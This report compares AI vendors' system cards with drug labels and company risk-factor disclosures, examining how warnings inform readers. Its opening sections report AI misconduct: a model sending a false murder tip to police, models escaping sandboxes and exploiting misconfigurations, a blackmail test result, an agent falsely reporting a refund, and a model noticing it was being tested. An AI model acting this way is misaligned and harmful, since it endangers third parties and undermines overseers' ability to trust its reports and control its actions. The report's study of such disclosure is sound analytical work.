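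Anthropic's October 2025 system card for Haiku 4.5 omits the full results of a set of tests in which a model could, for example, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. Haiku 4.5 had often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, and Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its real behavior. This is the clearest case among the five of a vendor withholding results. It is also fairly harmless, because Anthropic disclosed the decision and its reason, and the missing numbers would have been a poor guide to how the model fills in web forms.

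The police learned of the tip on October 7, 81 days after Claude sent it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them. Fortune's account doesn't separate the time Anthropic took to notice the tip from the time it took to report it. The company could have noticed the tip in July and delayed reporting it, or its monitoring could have been so slow that it didn't notice until late September.

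In between, on August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a search of recent internal tests for cases where a model had escaped its sandbox or exploited a misconfiguration. The search found that models had used some misconfigurations, but it found no resulting compromise of outside systems. In September, after a wider search, the company reported no other case as severe as the four break-ins. Both statements are consistent with a false tip to the police, which was less severe and did not compromise a system, but a reader could easily have concluded from them that nothing else of note had happened.

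Anthropic responded by changing its training and suspending live internet access in its internal evaluations. It also plans to publish more frequent reports on model behavior, separate from its system cards and risk reports. These should especially help users of older models, because a system card written for a launch is a poor place to report what the vendor learns afterwards. Haiku 4.5, for example, had been out for nine months when it sent the tip.

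### What five failures can't measure

The comparison includes only cases where something went wrong, so it can give a rough idea of how often the documents warned of a failure beforehand, but not of how often their warnings came true.

Suppose a vendor's models fail in 12 serious ways over a year, and its cards had specifically warned of 10 of them. Then 83% of the failures had a warning, however many warnings the vendor issued in all. If it issued 20 specific warnings, half of them came true, and deployers would have good reason to take the next one very seriously. If it issued 1,000, only 1% came true, and no deployer could have prepared for them all. A vendor could even raise the share of failures with a warning to 100% by listing every failure anyone can imagine.

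To revise its estimate of a model, the furniture shop needs to know how often documents report problems for models that misbehave and how often they do so for models that don't. Past failures are evidence only about the first rate. They also leave out some warnings. Anthropic's blackmail result for Claude Opus 4 was a very specific warning, but none of these five failures matches it, so a study that starts from failures would not count it.

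The choice of cases also favors vendors that don't report failures. Three of the five cases come from Anthropic, which searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and published what it found. A vendor that never searches its records will have fewer known failures to compare with its documents, so it may look better. Anthropic's share of the cases therefore doesn't show that Claude models fail more often than others.

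Hindsight also makes the warnings look better. Anyone who already knows about the break-ins can search a 300-page card and find a passage that seems to anticipate them. Anthropic chose the examples of price-fixing and credential searches, and it had an interest in showing that the failures were not of a new kind. A fairer test would have people who don't know what happened read the old cards and write down which failures they expect.

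A better study would start by listing every specific warning in the cards that vendors published in, say, January 2026, then check over the next year whether each behavior appeared in use. It would need reports from deployers as well as vendors, including deployers whose agents had caused no trouble.

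## Why do drug labels list so many side effects?

A company that listed every imaginable harm could not be accused of leaving one out. Drug manufacturers have come much closer to doing this than AI vendors. In 2009, a typical US package insert listed 49 side effects, and the longest listed 525.

### How a US label comes about

The manufacturer drafts the label and submits it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with its application to sell the drug. Since 1962, the manufacturer has also had to prove that the drug is safe and works when used as the label describes. The FDA reviews the evidence and approves the exact text of the label. The FDA's *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug* (2006) says the label is written for doctors and other health professionals, not patients.

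Trials before approval can't find every harm. If a drug injures one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has about a 26% chance of including at least one case. Manufacturers therefore have to keep watching for harms after the drug goes on sale, and must add a warning as soon as there is reasonable evidence linking the drug to a serious hazard. They usually need the FDA's approval before they change a label, but they can add or strengthen a warning as soon as they have filed the change, which the FDA then reviews and may reject. Since 2007, the FDA has also been able to order label changes.

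Removing a warning is generally harder than adding one, because removal requires approval in advance. In *A Longitudinal Analysis of Black Box Warnings*, Rajendran, Kondampati and colleagues (2024) reviewed changes to boxed warnings from 2015 to January 2024 and counted 65 new warnings, 151 revised ones and only nine removals. About 78% of the new and revised warnings were based on evidence that emerged after the drug went on sale. In one removal, the FDA dropped the boxed warning about amputations for the diabetes drug canagliflozin, after new trials suggested that the risk was lower than it had thought. Labels would probably grow over time even without lawsuits, because evidence of harm accumulates and old warnings tend to stay.

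### Why leaving a harm out costs more

Failure to warn is a legal claim that a product caused harm because its manufacturer did not disclose a risk it knew or should have known about. Such claims can make a missing warning much more expensive for the manufacturer than an unnecessary one.

Suppose a company receives a few reports of hair loss and thinks there is a 1% chance that its drug is the cause. If it is, and the label doesn't mention hair loss, lawsuits will cost the company $20 million. The expected cost of leaving it out is $200,000. Adding two words to a list of 70 side effects might put off a few doctors and cost $10,000 in sales. The company should add the words, even if the chance is only 0.1%. These numbers are invented, but the real ones could easily differ by as much.

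A drug company loses sales if a prominent warning drives away customers, but it doesn't bear the burden of a longer list of side effects. Doctors spend the extra time reading it, and patients are harmed if a doctor overlooks something important. The company might therefore resist a boxed warning while adding minor side effects quite freely.

The best-known case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine, a musician, lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinician injected Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan directly into her vein and some of it reached an artery. The label mentioned gangrene and amputation but had no specific warning about this method of injection, which is riskier than using a drip. A Vermont jury awarded her $7.4 million, which the trial court reduced because she had already settled with the clinic. Wyeth argued that the FDA's approval of the label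 protected it from the claim. The Supreme Court disagreed, ruling six to three that a manufacturer is responsible for its label at all times and that Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA.

Wyeth's label already listed the injury, so a longer list of side effects would not have protected the company from liability. The label lacked a clear warning about how the injury happens, although there had been at least 20 similar amputations. In principle, then, a company can reduce its liability by making its warnings more specific. But a company that can't predict which omission a jury will punish may still add more warnings of every kind.

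The FDA made a similar argument in 2006, claiming that lawsuits encourage "defensive labeling", meaning warnings that lack good scientific support. It worried that doctors would then miss the serious dangers or avoid useful drugs. The agency had objected to speculative warnings as early as 1979. But in 2006 it was also arguing that its approval of a label should block many of these lawsuits, so it had an interest in describing them as harmful. The Supreme Court refused to defer to the FDA on whether approval blocks such lawsuits, partly because the agency had reversed its long-standing position without a reasoned explanation.

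### Counting side effects

The main evidence on the length of the lists comes from Duke, Friedlin and Ryan, who published *A Quantitative Analysis of Adverse Events and "Overwarning" in Drug Labeling* in 2011. According to PsychiatryOnline, they collected the labels from DailyMed, a federal website, on December 17, 2009, and used software to extract the adverse events. An earlier study had found the software 94% accurate.

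The software extracted 534,125 adverse events from 5,602 labels. The median was 49 different events per label, but a minority of very long labels raised the mean to 69.8. About one label in ten (588) had more than 150 events, and 84 had more than 300. The total works out to about 95 events per label, well above the mean, so it presumably includes events that appear more than once on the same label.

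Labels for newer drugs listed more side effects than labels for older ones. The median was 43 for drugs approved in the 1960s and 63 for those approved in the decade before the study, according to a summary by the UCSF School of Pharmacy. The 200 most commonly dispensed drugs also had longer lists than the rest, and drugs used in psychiatry, neurology and rheumatology had the longest lists.

Duke has suggested that much of this labeling protects manufacturers from lawsuits. This interpretation is plausible, but the software only counted side effects and could not establish why they were listed. The paper also offered more innocent explanations, which the medical blog Better Health summarises. Newer drugs go through stricter trials and closer monitoring, widely used drugs generate more reports, and the long lists for psychiatric and neurological drugs may partly reflect the patients who take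 them. Fear of lawsuits could produce some of the same patterns, because a widely used drug has more potential plaintiffs.

A long list isn't proof of overwarning, either. A cancer drug may really cause 150 different problems.

### Can lawsuits explain the length?

Comparing labels for the same drugs in several countries is more informative, because a drug's effects should be similar everywhere while the courts differ. *Speaking the same language?* (Kesselheim, Franklin and colleagues, including Duke, 2013) did this for 20 top-selling drugs, again using software. On average, Canadian labels listed 50% more adverse reactions than US ones, while British labels listed 15% fewer and Australian labels 21% fewer.

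If lawsuits alone determined the length, the US should probably come first, because manufacturers are usually thought to face the most litigation there. Canadian patients can also sue over undisclosed side effects, and law firms such as Siskinds advertise for these cases. But it would be surprising if manufacturers feared Canadian courts so much more than American ones. The order of the other three countries fits the lawsuit explanation better, but it would also fit many other differences between them.

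The format of the Canadian documents may inflate their side-effect count. Mondaq's *How to find the risks linked to your prescriptions* describes a Canadian document with three parts, one of which repeats the main side effects in plain language for patients. If the software counted a medical term and its everyday equivalent as two reactions, the Canadian total would be higher even though the document gave no extra warnings. This is a guess that someone would have to check by hand.

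Kesselheim and colleagues also found that the severity of the listed reactions did not differ between the countries. If American manufacturers padded their labels mainly with trivial complaints, US labels should list milder reactions on average than British ones. But a company afraid of lawsuits might just as readily add serious harms whose link to the drug is doubtful.

Eriksson, Aagaard and colleagues compared the Danish and US product information documents for 40 drugs by hand (*Discrepancies in listed adverse drug reactions in pharmaceutical product information*, 2014). Of the 4,003 reactions listed, 39% appeared only in the US document and 8% only in the Danish one. That is about 92 reactions per drug in the US and 61 in Denmark, even though the official guidelines are almost identical. The researchers mention that US manufacturers might list too many reactions to protect themselves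 in legal disputes, but add that this "has not been investigated".

Their data suggest that lawsuits are at most part of the explanation. For drugs whose US and Danish documents seemed to rely on the same clinical study, 26% of reactions appeared only in the US document, compared with 44% for the other drugs. So some of the gap probably comes from manufacturers using different evidence. The gap also varied widely between drugs. For the antidepressant venlafaxine, 74% of reactions appeared only in the US document. For the stomach drug rabeprazole, none did, and 45% appeared only in the Danish one. Antidepressants may attract more lawsuits than stomach drugs, but American lawsuits can't explain why the Danish list for rabeprazole was longer.

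Litigation probably makes US labels somewhat longer. A stronger test would compare the same drugs' labels before and after a change in liability rules, which would remove most of the other differences between countries.

### Ranking the warnings and cutting the list

The FDA has tried to make the most important warnings stand out by dividing the harms on US labels among three main sections. The boxed warning covers the gravest harms, such as those that can kill, "Warnings and Precautions" covers other clinically significant harms, and "Adverse Reactions" gives the overall picture. *Study of serious adverse drug reactions using FDA-approved drug labeling and MedDRA* (Wu, Ingle and colleagues, 2019) examined the labels of 1,164 drugs. The boxed warnings contained 460 different medical terms, the most frequent being "death", compared with 2,023 in Warnings and Precautions and 2,961 in Adverse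 Reactions.

The ranking therefore separates grave dangers from the rest, but many labels carry boxed warnings. Wu and colleagues found one on 31.5% of the labels. Bindel and Seifert (2026), in *US Food and Drug Administration black box warnings*, counted 626 drugs with a boxed warning and sorted the harms into 22 categories, with an average of 1.6 categories per drug. A doctor who sees boxed warnings every day may pay less attention to each, but these counts don't show whether the warnings change prescribing.

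In 2006, the FDA introduced a new format for the labels of new and recently approved drugs. It begins with "Highlights", a summary of at most half a page. Any boxed warning also appears there, in a short version of no more than 20 lines that doesn't count toward the half page. The Highlights also give the year of the drug's first US approval and the date of any recent major change to the most important sections. Manufacturers need advance approval for most changes to the Highlights, so they can't fill the half page with defensive additions. A table of contents and the full information follow.

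The FDA's *Adverse Reactions Section of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2006) also gives advice on what belongs in the full list. It distinguishes adverse events, which are anything bad that happens to a patient taking the drug, from adverse reactions, which there is some basis to believe the drug caused. Only reactions belong on the label. If 8% of patients taking the drug and 8% of those taking a placebo get headaches, the manufacturer should normally leave headaches out.

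The standard of evidence depends on how serious the harm is. A single case of liver failure can be enough to list it, because liver failure is unusual in people not taking a drug that causes it. A rare but minor complaint needs strong evidence. The guidance also discourages words such as "rare" and "well-tolerated" in favor of numbers. Labels list reactions from trials with the number of patients and usually the rate in a comparison group. They list reactions reported after the drug went on sale separately, because nobody knows how many patients those reports come from.

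This advice is sensible but not binding, and it doesn't seem to have shortened the lists. Duke and his colleagues found that labels in the 2006 format listed more adverse events than other labels, and they saw no sign that the guidance had reduced overwarning. The comparison is slightly unfair to the FDA, because the new format applied mainly to newer drugs, which had longer lists anyway, and because the researchers collected the labels only three and a half years after the rule took effect.

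There doesn't seem to be a later count that repeats Duke's method, so it's unclear whether the lists have shrunk. Eriksson and colleagues found an average of 92 reactions per US document in labels retrieved in 2012, but they chose widely used drugs and included several antidepressants, so their average can't show a trend. Wu and colleagues counted the different terms that appeared across all labels, which is little help in judging the length of any one label. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, a review of how drug information reaches doctors and patients, still describes FDA-approved labels as "lengthy and difficult to navigate", although it acknowledges that the fixed order of sections helps clinicians who have learned it.

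The labels could have become clearer without becoming shorter. A doctor who reads only the Highlights might be better off than before even if the full list has doubled, and counting side effects would not show that improvement. The 2006 format was probably worth introducing for this reason, but its effect on the length of the lists has been disappointing.

### What carries over to AI documents

If courts apply failure-to-warn law to AI models, vendors will have the same reason as drug companies to add warnings about doubtful risks, because a general caution does a vendor almost no harm. They will have much less reason to put an embarrassing test result at the top of a system card.

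The FDA's advice on numbers would improve many system cards. OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra is "significantly less likely" than its predecessor to take harmful actions has the same fault as calling a drug "well-tolerated". A better entry for the furniture shop, using invented figures, would be that the model falsely reported a refund in 12 of 4,000 simulated conversations, compared with 60 for the previous model. The vendor could list incidents from real use separately, as drug manufacturers do, so readers don't mistake a handful of reports for a rate.

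A half-page summary would also be easy to copy, but someone has to choose what goes in it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentioned flattery, even in summaries several pages long.

Regulated disclosures can still contain boilerplate. The FDA recommends that labels include a standard caution that side-effect rates from one drug's trials can't be directly compared with another's and may not match rates in practice. The caution is true, and new readers may need it, but it doesn't help a doctor choose between drugs. OpenAI's caution about the limits of its alignment tests likewise doesn't help a deployer choose between models.

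The most important difference between drug labels and system cards is how much a reader can trust them. The FDA reviews the trial data, approves the label's wording and can take action against a manufacturer whose label is false or misleading. AI vendors choose their own tests, and no regulator approves the text of their system cards. So a doctor who reads that 5% of patients in a controlled trial had nausea, compared with 2% on placebo, has better grounds for believing it than a deployer usually has for believing a figure in a system card.

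AI tests also lack an exact equivalent of the placebo group, which shows how often patients feel sick without the drug. The closest comparison for the shop might be its own employees, who also sometimes tell a customer that a refund has gone out when it hasn't. If they do this in 1% of conversations, an agent that does it in 0.3% may be an improvement. A vendor can't supply that baseline, because it depends on the shop.

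Drug labels and AI disclosure documents also tend to have opposite problems. The FDA struggles to keep doubtful harms off labels, while auditors of AI documents mostly find that important subjects are missing. If the developers of half the popular open-weight models have never tested them for deception, shortening those models' lists of limitations won't help. Rules that punished every omission might fill such gaps, but they could also make AI documents as overloaded as a drug label with 525 side effects.

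Finally, a drug is a much more stable product than a model. A pill contains the same compound in the trial and in the pharmacy, but a model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, and both the vendor and the shop may change how it behaves after the vendor has tested it.

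## Do company risk factors inform investors, and why does generic wording persist?

A publicly traded company writes its own risk warnings. Unlike the FDA with drug labels, the SEC doesn't approve the wording in advance, though its staff may review the annual report later and ask for changes. This makes risk factors a closer comparison for system cards than drug labels are. Researchers can also compare the warnings with share prices and court rulings, which they can't yet do systematically for AI documents. They have found that specific warnings seem to inform investors better than vague ones but do worse in court.

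### Two or three pages became fifteen or more

Until 2005, companies had to list their risks only when they offered securities for sale. The SEC then extended the requirement to annual and quarterly reports, in a section called Item 1A. Companies had to describe the most significant factors that made them speculative or risky, and the SEC told them to avoid generic risks that could apply to any company.

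Paul Atkins, who now chairs the SEC, supported the rule as a commissioner. In a February 2026 speech, published as *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, he recalled that the commissioners had expected perhaps "two or three pages" on what keeps managers awake at night. The section, which he called "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers", is now, on average, one of the longest in an annual report.

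The SEC tried to shorten the risk factor section in 2020. Companies now have to disclose "material" risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important, instead of the "most significant" ones. They have to group the risks under headings and put generic ones at the end, under "General Risk Factors". If the section is longer than 15 pages, they have to add a summary of at most two pages. According to the National Law Review, the SEC believed the changes would make the warnings more tailored and potentially shorter.

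Some companies may have cut their sections to under 15 pages, but Atkins acknowledges that many more kept the long version and added a summary at the top. *Risk Factor Length Still Not Decreasing but Holding Stable* (2023) describes an analysis by Deloitte and the University of Southern California of 440 companies in the S&P 500. Their risk factor sections grew longer after the amendments and levelled off only in 2023. Readers may still be better off with the summary, as with the Highlights on drug labels. But the summary requirement made a long section only slightly more work, and companies still had the same reasons to write one.

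### Riskier companies write more about risk

If every company printed the same warnings, investors couldn't learn anything about a particular company from them. Campbell, Chen and colleagues tested this in 2014 by counting the risk-related words in each company's risk-factor section. *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) summarises their results and those of a similar study by Kravet and Muslu. Companies with a lot of debt wrote more about debt, and companies whose share prices had been volatile wrote more about company-specific risks.

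Campbell and colleagues also found that companies using more risk words later had more volatile shares and higher betas. (A share's beta measures how strongly it moves with the whole market.) This held after they allowed for each share's past volatility and beta, so the shares' history did not fully explain the link between the warnings and future risk.

The SEC gave all companies the same instructions, and their disclosures still differed in ways that matched their risks, which is encouraging evidence for mandatory disclosure. It doesn't show that the warnings were well written, because a vague sentence about risk can add as much to a word count as a precise one. Campbell and colleagues also found that companies faced a higher cost of capital when they disclosed more risk, which gives managers a reason to disclose less.

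### Counting names and numbers

Hope and colleagues wanted to measure how precise the warnings were. They used software to find seven kinds of specific item and divided the count by the length of the section:

specificity = (names of people, places and organisations + percentages, sums of money, dates and times) / total words

Their example of a specific sentence is "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply." It has two specific items, China and Microsoft, in nine words, so its specificity score is about 0.22. The vague version, "One of our geographic segments relies heavily on one supplier", scores zero. An investor who reads news that Microsoft is cutting supplies to China can act on the first sentence but not the second.

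The researchers applied the formula to 14,865 annual reports filed from 2006 to 2011. On average, about 5% of the words in the risk factors were specific, a lower share than in the rest of the report. The risk factor sections became longer over those years, but the number of specific items grew more slowly than the number of words.

To check the measure, the researchers asked accounting students to rate extracts from 94 of the sections. The students' ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with the software's, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is decent, but the formula could still miss a lot. A company could raise its score by mentioning dates and places that have nothing to do with its risks. A system card full of mathematics scores would also rate as very specific, even if it did not cover deception at all.

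Share prices moved more around a filing when its risk factors were more specific. Hope and colleagues measured the size of the move over the three days around the filing and ignored its direction, because precise information about risk can be good or bad news. The average move was 4%. An increase of one standard deviation in specificity, or about three additional specific items per 100 words, was associated with a move 0.08 percentage points larger, which is about 8 cents on a $100 share.

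The effect is small, but an annual report contains much besides risk factors, and the company has usually announced its earnings before filing it. Trading volume also rose slightly with specificity, though the statistical evidence was weaker.

The researchers tested whether companies with more specific risk factors have more volatile shares anyway. They compared each company's 2006 specificity score with share-price moves around its annual reports in 2001–2004, before Item 1A existed, and found no significant relationship.

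Numbers seem to have mattered more than names. Hope and colleagues split the measure into the two and found that the market reaction was clearly related to the numbers, especially sums of money and dates. The relationship with names of people, places and organisations was in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

Specific warnings also seem to help professional analysts. Morgan Stanley requires its analysts to value each share in a base case, an optimistic case and a pessimistic case. The spread is the gap between the optimistic and pessimistic values, as a percentage of the base case. For example, a share valued at $100 in the base case, $130 in the optimistic case and $67 in the pessimistic case has a spread of 63%, the average in the study. If analysts understand which companies are risky, the companies they give wider spreads should be the ones whose share prices end up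 further from the base case.

Hope and colleagues tested this on 627 cases, using only companies in the top and bottom fifths for specificity. In the top fifth, wider analyst spreads went with larger misses a year later. In the bottom fifth, there was no significant relationship, so the spreads were little help in judging which of those companies were riskier. Analysts also gave narrower spreads for companies with more specific disclosures.

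This is the study's most interesting result, but it comes from one bank and a fairly small sample. Companies with specific risk factors may also be easier to analyse for other reasons. Utilities had the most specific risk factors of any industry, and their business is probably more predictable than most. The researchers controlled for industry and many other differences, but couldn't control for everything that makes a company easy to understand.

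Hope and colleagues used research spending to measure how much a company had to hide from competitors, assuming that companies developing new products have more secrets. By this measure, companies with more to hide were less specific about their risks. The market reaction to specificity was significant only among companies that reported no research spending, about half the sample. For share prices, though, the difference between the two groups could have been due to chance.

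AI vendors spend heavily on research, so this motive is strong for them. Anthropic gave commercial sensitivity as one reason for redacting METR's evidence. But the motive applies much more to training methods than to rates of misbehavior, because a rival would learn little about how to build a model from knowing how often the model falsely reports a refund.

### What investors miss

In *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?*, Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2019) found that the market responded less to unexpected risk factors after the 2007–2009 financial crisis than before it. The reports Hope studied mostly date from the years around the crisis, so the benefits Hope measured may be smaller now.

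One explanation is that companies added so many defensive warnings that a new one no longer gave investors much information. Another is that the information was still there but fewer investors noticed it. Researchers can't easily distinguish the two using share prices in the days after a filing, but experiments on how investors read such warnings can help.

*Lazy Prices* (2020), by Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, supports the second explanation. They compared each company's reports from 1995 to 2014 with its earlier ones. Companies that changed their wording a lot had lower returns in the following months than companies that mostly kept theirs, and changes to the risk factors were especially informative. But prices hardly reacted when the reports came out. An investor who bought shares in the companies that mostly kept their wording and bet against those that changed it a lot could have earned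 up to 1.88% a month more than standard models of risk would predict.

Repeated wording makes changes easier to find. If a company copies 40 pages from last year and rewrites one paragraph, software can quickly find that paragraph, which is probably the one worth reading. A deployer could compare two versions of a vendor's system card in the same way. This would work less well for cards that cover different models, because vendors change the tests and rearrange the sections.

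Filzen, McBrayer and Shannon (2023), in *Risk Factor Disclosures*, found a similar delay in investors' reactions to quarterly reports. Companies that updated their risk factors had lower returns later, which suggests investors hadn't fully reacted at the time. The delay came mainly from updates that were important but less specific about how the risk would affect the company's finances. Analysts also underreacted to these updates.

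This fits the results on specificity. A vague warning can contain news, because the company had some reason to add it. But investors take longer to work out what the news is, and some lose money before they do.

### Wording that everyone shares

A sentence can be vague without being standard. A furniture maker's warning that "people may go off brown" would contain nothing specific, but probably no other company has written it. Standard sentences can also include specific details. Many companies mention the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 in nearly identical sentences, and the date counts as a specific item.

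Researchers therefore also measure how much of its wording a company shares with its industry. Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2018), in a draft of *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, adapted an earlier method for this. They collected three-word phrases that appear in 10% to 90% of the risk factors in an industry. They classed a sentence as standardised if it contained at least ten of these phrases, or if these phrases made up at least 10% of its three-word phrases. The score is the share of the section's words that are in standardised sentences.

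The threshold for counting a sentence as generic is fairly low. A 20-word sentence has 18 overlapping three-word phrases, and only two need to be common ones, such as "could adversely affect" and "adversely affect our". The researchers tried stricter cutoffs and got similar results on how the SEC responds to generic wording.

The correlation between this measure and the lack of specific items was only 22%, so they measure rather different habits. Neither measure quite matches what this report calls boilerplate, though both are close. The specificity formula misses stock phrases that contain a date, and the phrase count also includes wording that two companies share because they are describing the same real problem.

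The Covid-19 pandemic was a useful test because it exposed almost every company to a new risk at once. Choi, Gulati, Liu and Pritchard studied how 3,000 companies described that risk from January 2020 to the end of 2023. The law firm Allen Matkins quotes their finding of "follow the leader" copying, in which companies repeated what the first ones had written. Some similarity was reasonable because every company faced the same virus, but investors mostly needed to know why it worried each particular company, and those reasons were very different for a cruise line and a maker of video games.

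### Why vague warnings do better in court

Companies keep writing this way even though vague warnings seem to serve investors badly. The law probably explains part of it.

Shareholders may sue when a company's forecast turns out wrong. In 1995, Congress worried that these lawsuits were discouraging companies from publishing forecasts, so it created a safe harbor in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act. A company gets full protection if its forecast comes with "meaningful" warnings about what could make the results differ. The judge can then usually dismiss the claim early, without asking what the company's managers knew. Without such warnings, the company may still win, but it has weaker protection and may face an expensive search of its files.

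Congress didn't define "meaningful", though the report that accompanied the law ruled out boilerplate. Since 2005, companies have mostly relied on Item 1A for these warnings.

Suppose a furniture maker forecasts that its sales will grow by 10%, and then a fire at a factory in Vietnam leaves it short of sofas. A warning only about a strike at the port of Los Angeles wouldn't have covered the fire. A judge might well accept a warning that supply chain disruptions could reduce sales, because it covers strikes, fires, floods and bankrupt suppliers. But a warning that broad gives investors very little information, because every furniture maker could print it. The company can also print both warnings, which is one way for a risk factor section to grow past 15 pages.

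Cazier and colleagues read more than 500 court opinions from 1996 to 2015 to see how judges treat risk-factor warnings. Judges who found the warnings inadequate most often said that the company had left out an important risk, while those who accepted them most often said simply that the company had warned of risks that could change its results. Some judges treated length as a sign of quality, including one who was impressed that Motorola's risk factors were "extensive and specific, extending beyond eight pages". Another accepted a company's warnings because they were almost identical to wording a higher court had already approved.

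The researchers then analysed 144 lawsuits from 2006 to 2015 in which the judge had ruled on the warnings. They ranked the companies' reports by length and by lack of specific items, relative to each company's most similar competitor. Judges were 7.6% less likely to rule the warnings inadequate when a report was at the upper quartile for length rather than the lower, and 13.7% less likely when it was at the upper quartile for lack of specific items. The researchers write "percent" but probably mean percentage points. Wording shared with the industry made no clear difference in court.

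The result for specificity came mainly from names, while Hope found that investors responded mainly to numbers. Companies might therefore be able to give investors more useful numbers with little legal risk. This is speculative, because the two studies looked at different companies and neither tested the idea. If it holds for AI vendors too, they might be able to publish the rates that deployers mostly need.

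Shared wording did seem to help companies in SEC reviews. Staff send a comment letter when they see a problem with a filing. Of 33,725 annual reports, 1,607 (4.8%) drew a letter about risk factors. Moving from the lower to the upper quartile in shared wording reduced the chance of a letter by about 0.5%. If this also means percentage points, the chance fell by roughly a tenth, from perhaps 4.8% to 4.3%.

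This is a little surprising, because SEC staff do complain about generic warnings. Hope and colleagues describe a letter in which a reviewer told Eagle Materials, a building-materials company, that its warning about the economy's effect on its pension assets was "too broad and generic". Lack of specificity was the most common complaint in 200 letters that Cazier and colleagues read.

But reviewers specialise by industry, and a report that resembles others in its industry may not catch their attention. Large audit firms also keep databases of past filings and comment letters, which they use to help clients write new ones. Staff asked for an additional risk factor in 57 of the 200 letters but asked for a removal in only seven, so a company that wants to avoid letters has little reason to cut anything.

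Cazier and colleagues acknowledge that these findings are correlational. Companies with vaguer warnings may differ in other ways that judges respond to. For example, a company about to lose its largest customer may name that customer in its risk factors and also publish a much too optimistic forecast. It would then do badly in court because of the forecast, not because its warnings were specific.

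The study covers only companies that shareholders sued and whose warnings a judge ruled on, which could also skew its results. If specific warnings deter weak lawsuits, the remaining suits against companies that gave such warnings will be stronger than average. Judges would then rule against those companies more often, even though being specific had protected them overall. The result for length also became less statistically certain once the researchers controlled for the topics that the warnings covered.

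Even so, the study makes it hard to believe that courts consistently punish vagueness, as Congress seems to have intended. A company's lawyers don't need proof of causation to choose vaguer wording. To take an invented example, if they think there is a 3% chance each year of a lawsuit over a forecast, and that losing the safe harbor would cost $20 million, then a 13.7 percentage point drop in the chance that a court will find the warnings inadequate is worth about $82,000 a year. Deleting a few names takes almost no effort, and the investors who lose information probably won't notice.

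Cazier and colleagues published the study in *The Accounting Review* in 2021. By then, courts were giving companies reason to be more careful with one kind of vague warning.

### Warning of something that has already happened

The safe harbor protects statements about the future. A company may mislead investors about the present if it warns that something "could" happen when it already has.

In March 2018, Google discovered that a software flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private profile data. Its parent company, Alphabet, had warned in its previous annual report that privacy and security problems could damage its reputation. In its next two quarterly reports, Alphabet told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the flaw to the public in October. Shareholders sued, and a lower court dismissed the case, but in 2021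 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived central parts of it. Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle.

Facebook faced a similar claim. Its 2016 annual report warned that the company could suffer if others improperly obtained or used its users' data. Shareholders argued that Facebook already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had done so. The Ninth Circuit let the claim proceed in 2023. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in November 2024 without ruling on its merits.

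In both cases, the appeals court decided only that the shareholders had a plausible claim. Courts elsewhere don't all agree. In a 2015 case about Yum! Brands, the owner of KFC, the Sixth Circuit held that investors would not ordinarily read a risk warning as a statement about whether the risk had already occurred.

In 2015, a group of shareholders sued Wayfair, an online furniture retailer, because it had warned about competition without naming its rival Overstock. A suit is only an allegation, but vague wording has legal risks too.

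The hypothetical-risk cases could make warnings considerably more informative by requiring companies that have had a serious data breach to say so. If every company warns only that a breach "could" occur, readers can't tell which companies have already had one.

Companies could easily get around this by writing that they "have experienced and may continue to experience" security incidents, which would be true of almost any company that counts minor ones. Courts could prevent that only by requiring some detail about how serious the incidents were, and it's unclear how many would.

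The same question arises when a vendor writes in a model card that the model may sometimes take actions the user did not intend. If the vendor's monitoring has already recorded such actions, "may" leaves out the most useful fact, which is that they have occurred. A vendor that sells shares to the public, as Anthropic plans to, has to consider this question in its risk factors as well as its model cards.

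### Would another safe harbor help?

In the February 2026 speech, Atkins proposed two ways to shorten risk factors. The SEC or the company could publish a separate list of risks that affect nearly everyone, such as natural disasters and new laws, and annual reports could refer to it. Alternatively, the SEC could create a safe harbor so that a company wouldn't be liable for leaving out the effects of publicised events likely to affect most companies.

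Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* (2026) reports that companies and industry groups asked the SEC for new safe harbors. They admitted that risk sections had grown because the disclosures discourage opportunistic lawsuits, not because shareholders find them useful. Investors wanted the SEC to keep strong disclosure requirements.

The shared list seems like a good idea for readers, who would lose almost nothing if sentences that are identical in every report moved elsewhere. But Corporate Compliance Insights points out that companies may keep their own long lists anyway, because they use them as a defense in court. The new safe harbor addresses that legal concern more directly, but Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026) notes that courts would have to decide which events are likely to affect "most companies",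 and they might disagree.

Neither idea would make it safer for a company to be specific about its own risks. A furniture maker could stop warning about earthquakes and pandemics, but a warning about "disruptions to our supply chain" would still protect it better than one that named its factory. The section would be shorter and easier to read, but the part that matters most to investors could stay just as vague. Judges could do more to encourage specific warnings by refusing the existing safe harbor to companies whose warnings would fit any competitor.

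As of early December, the SEC doesn't seem to have formally proposed either of Atkins's ideas. Fenwick's *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda* (2026) lists a proposal to "rationalize disclosure practices" that the agency expected to publish in October. In November, the agency proposed changes to the rules on executive pay, but the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) doesn't list the risk factor rule among those it would amend.

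## How does Anthropic describe the same models to investors and to customers?

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus, the document a company must publish before it first sells shares to the public. It describes much of the technology covered in the company's system cards and risk reports, but for investors, who can sue if the description misleads them. Comparing the documents gives some idea of how much a vendor's account depends on its audience.

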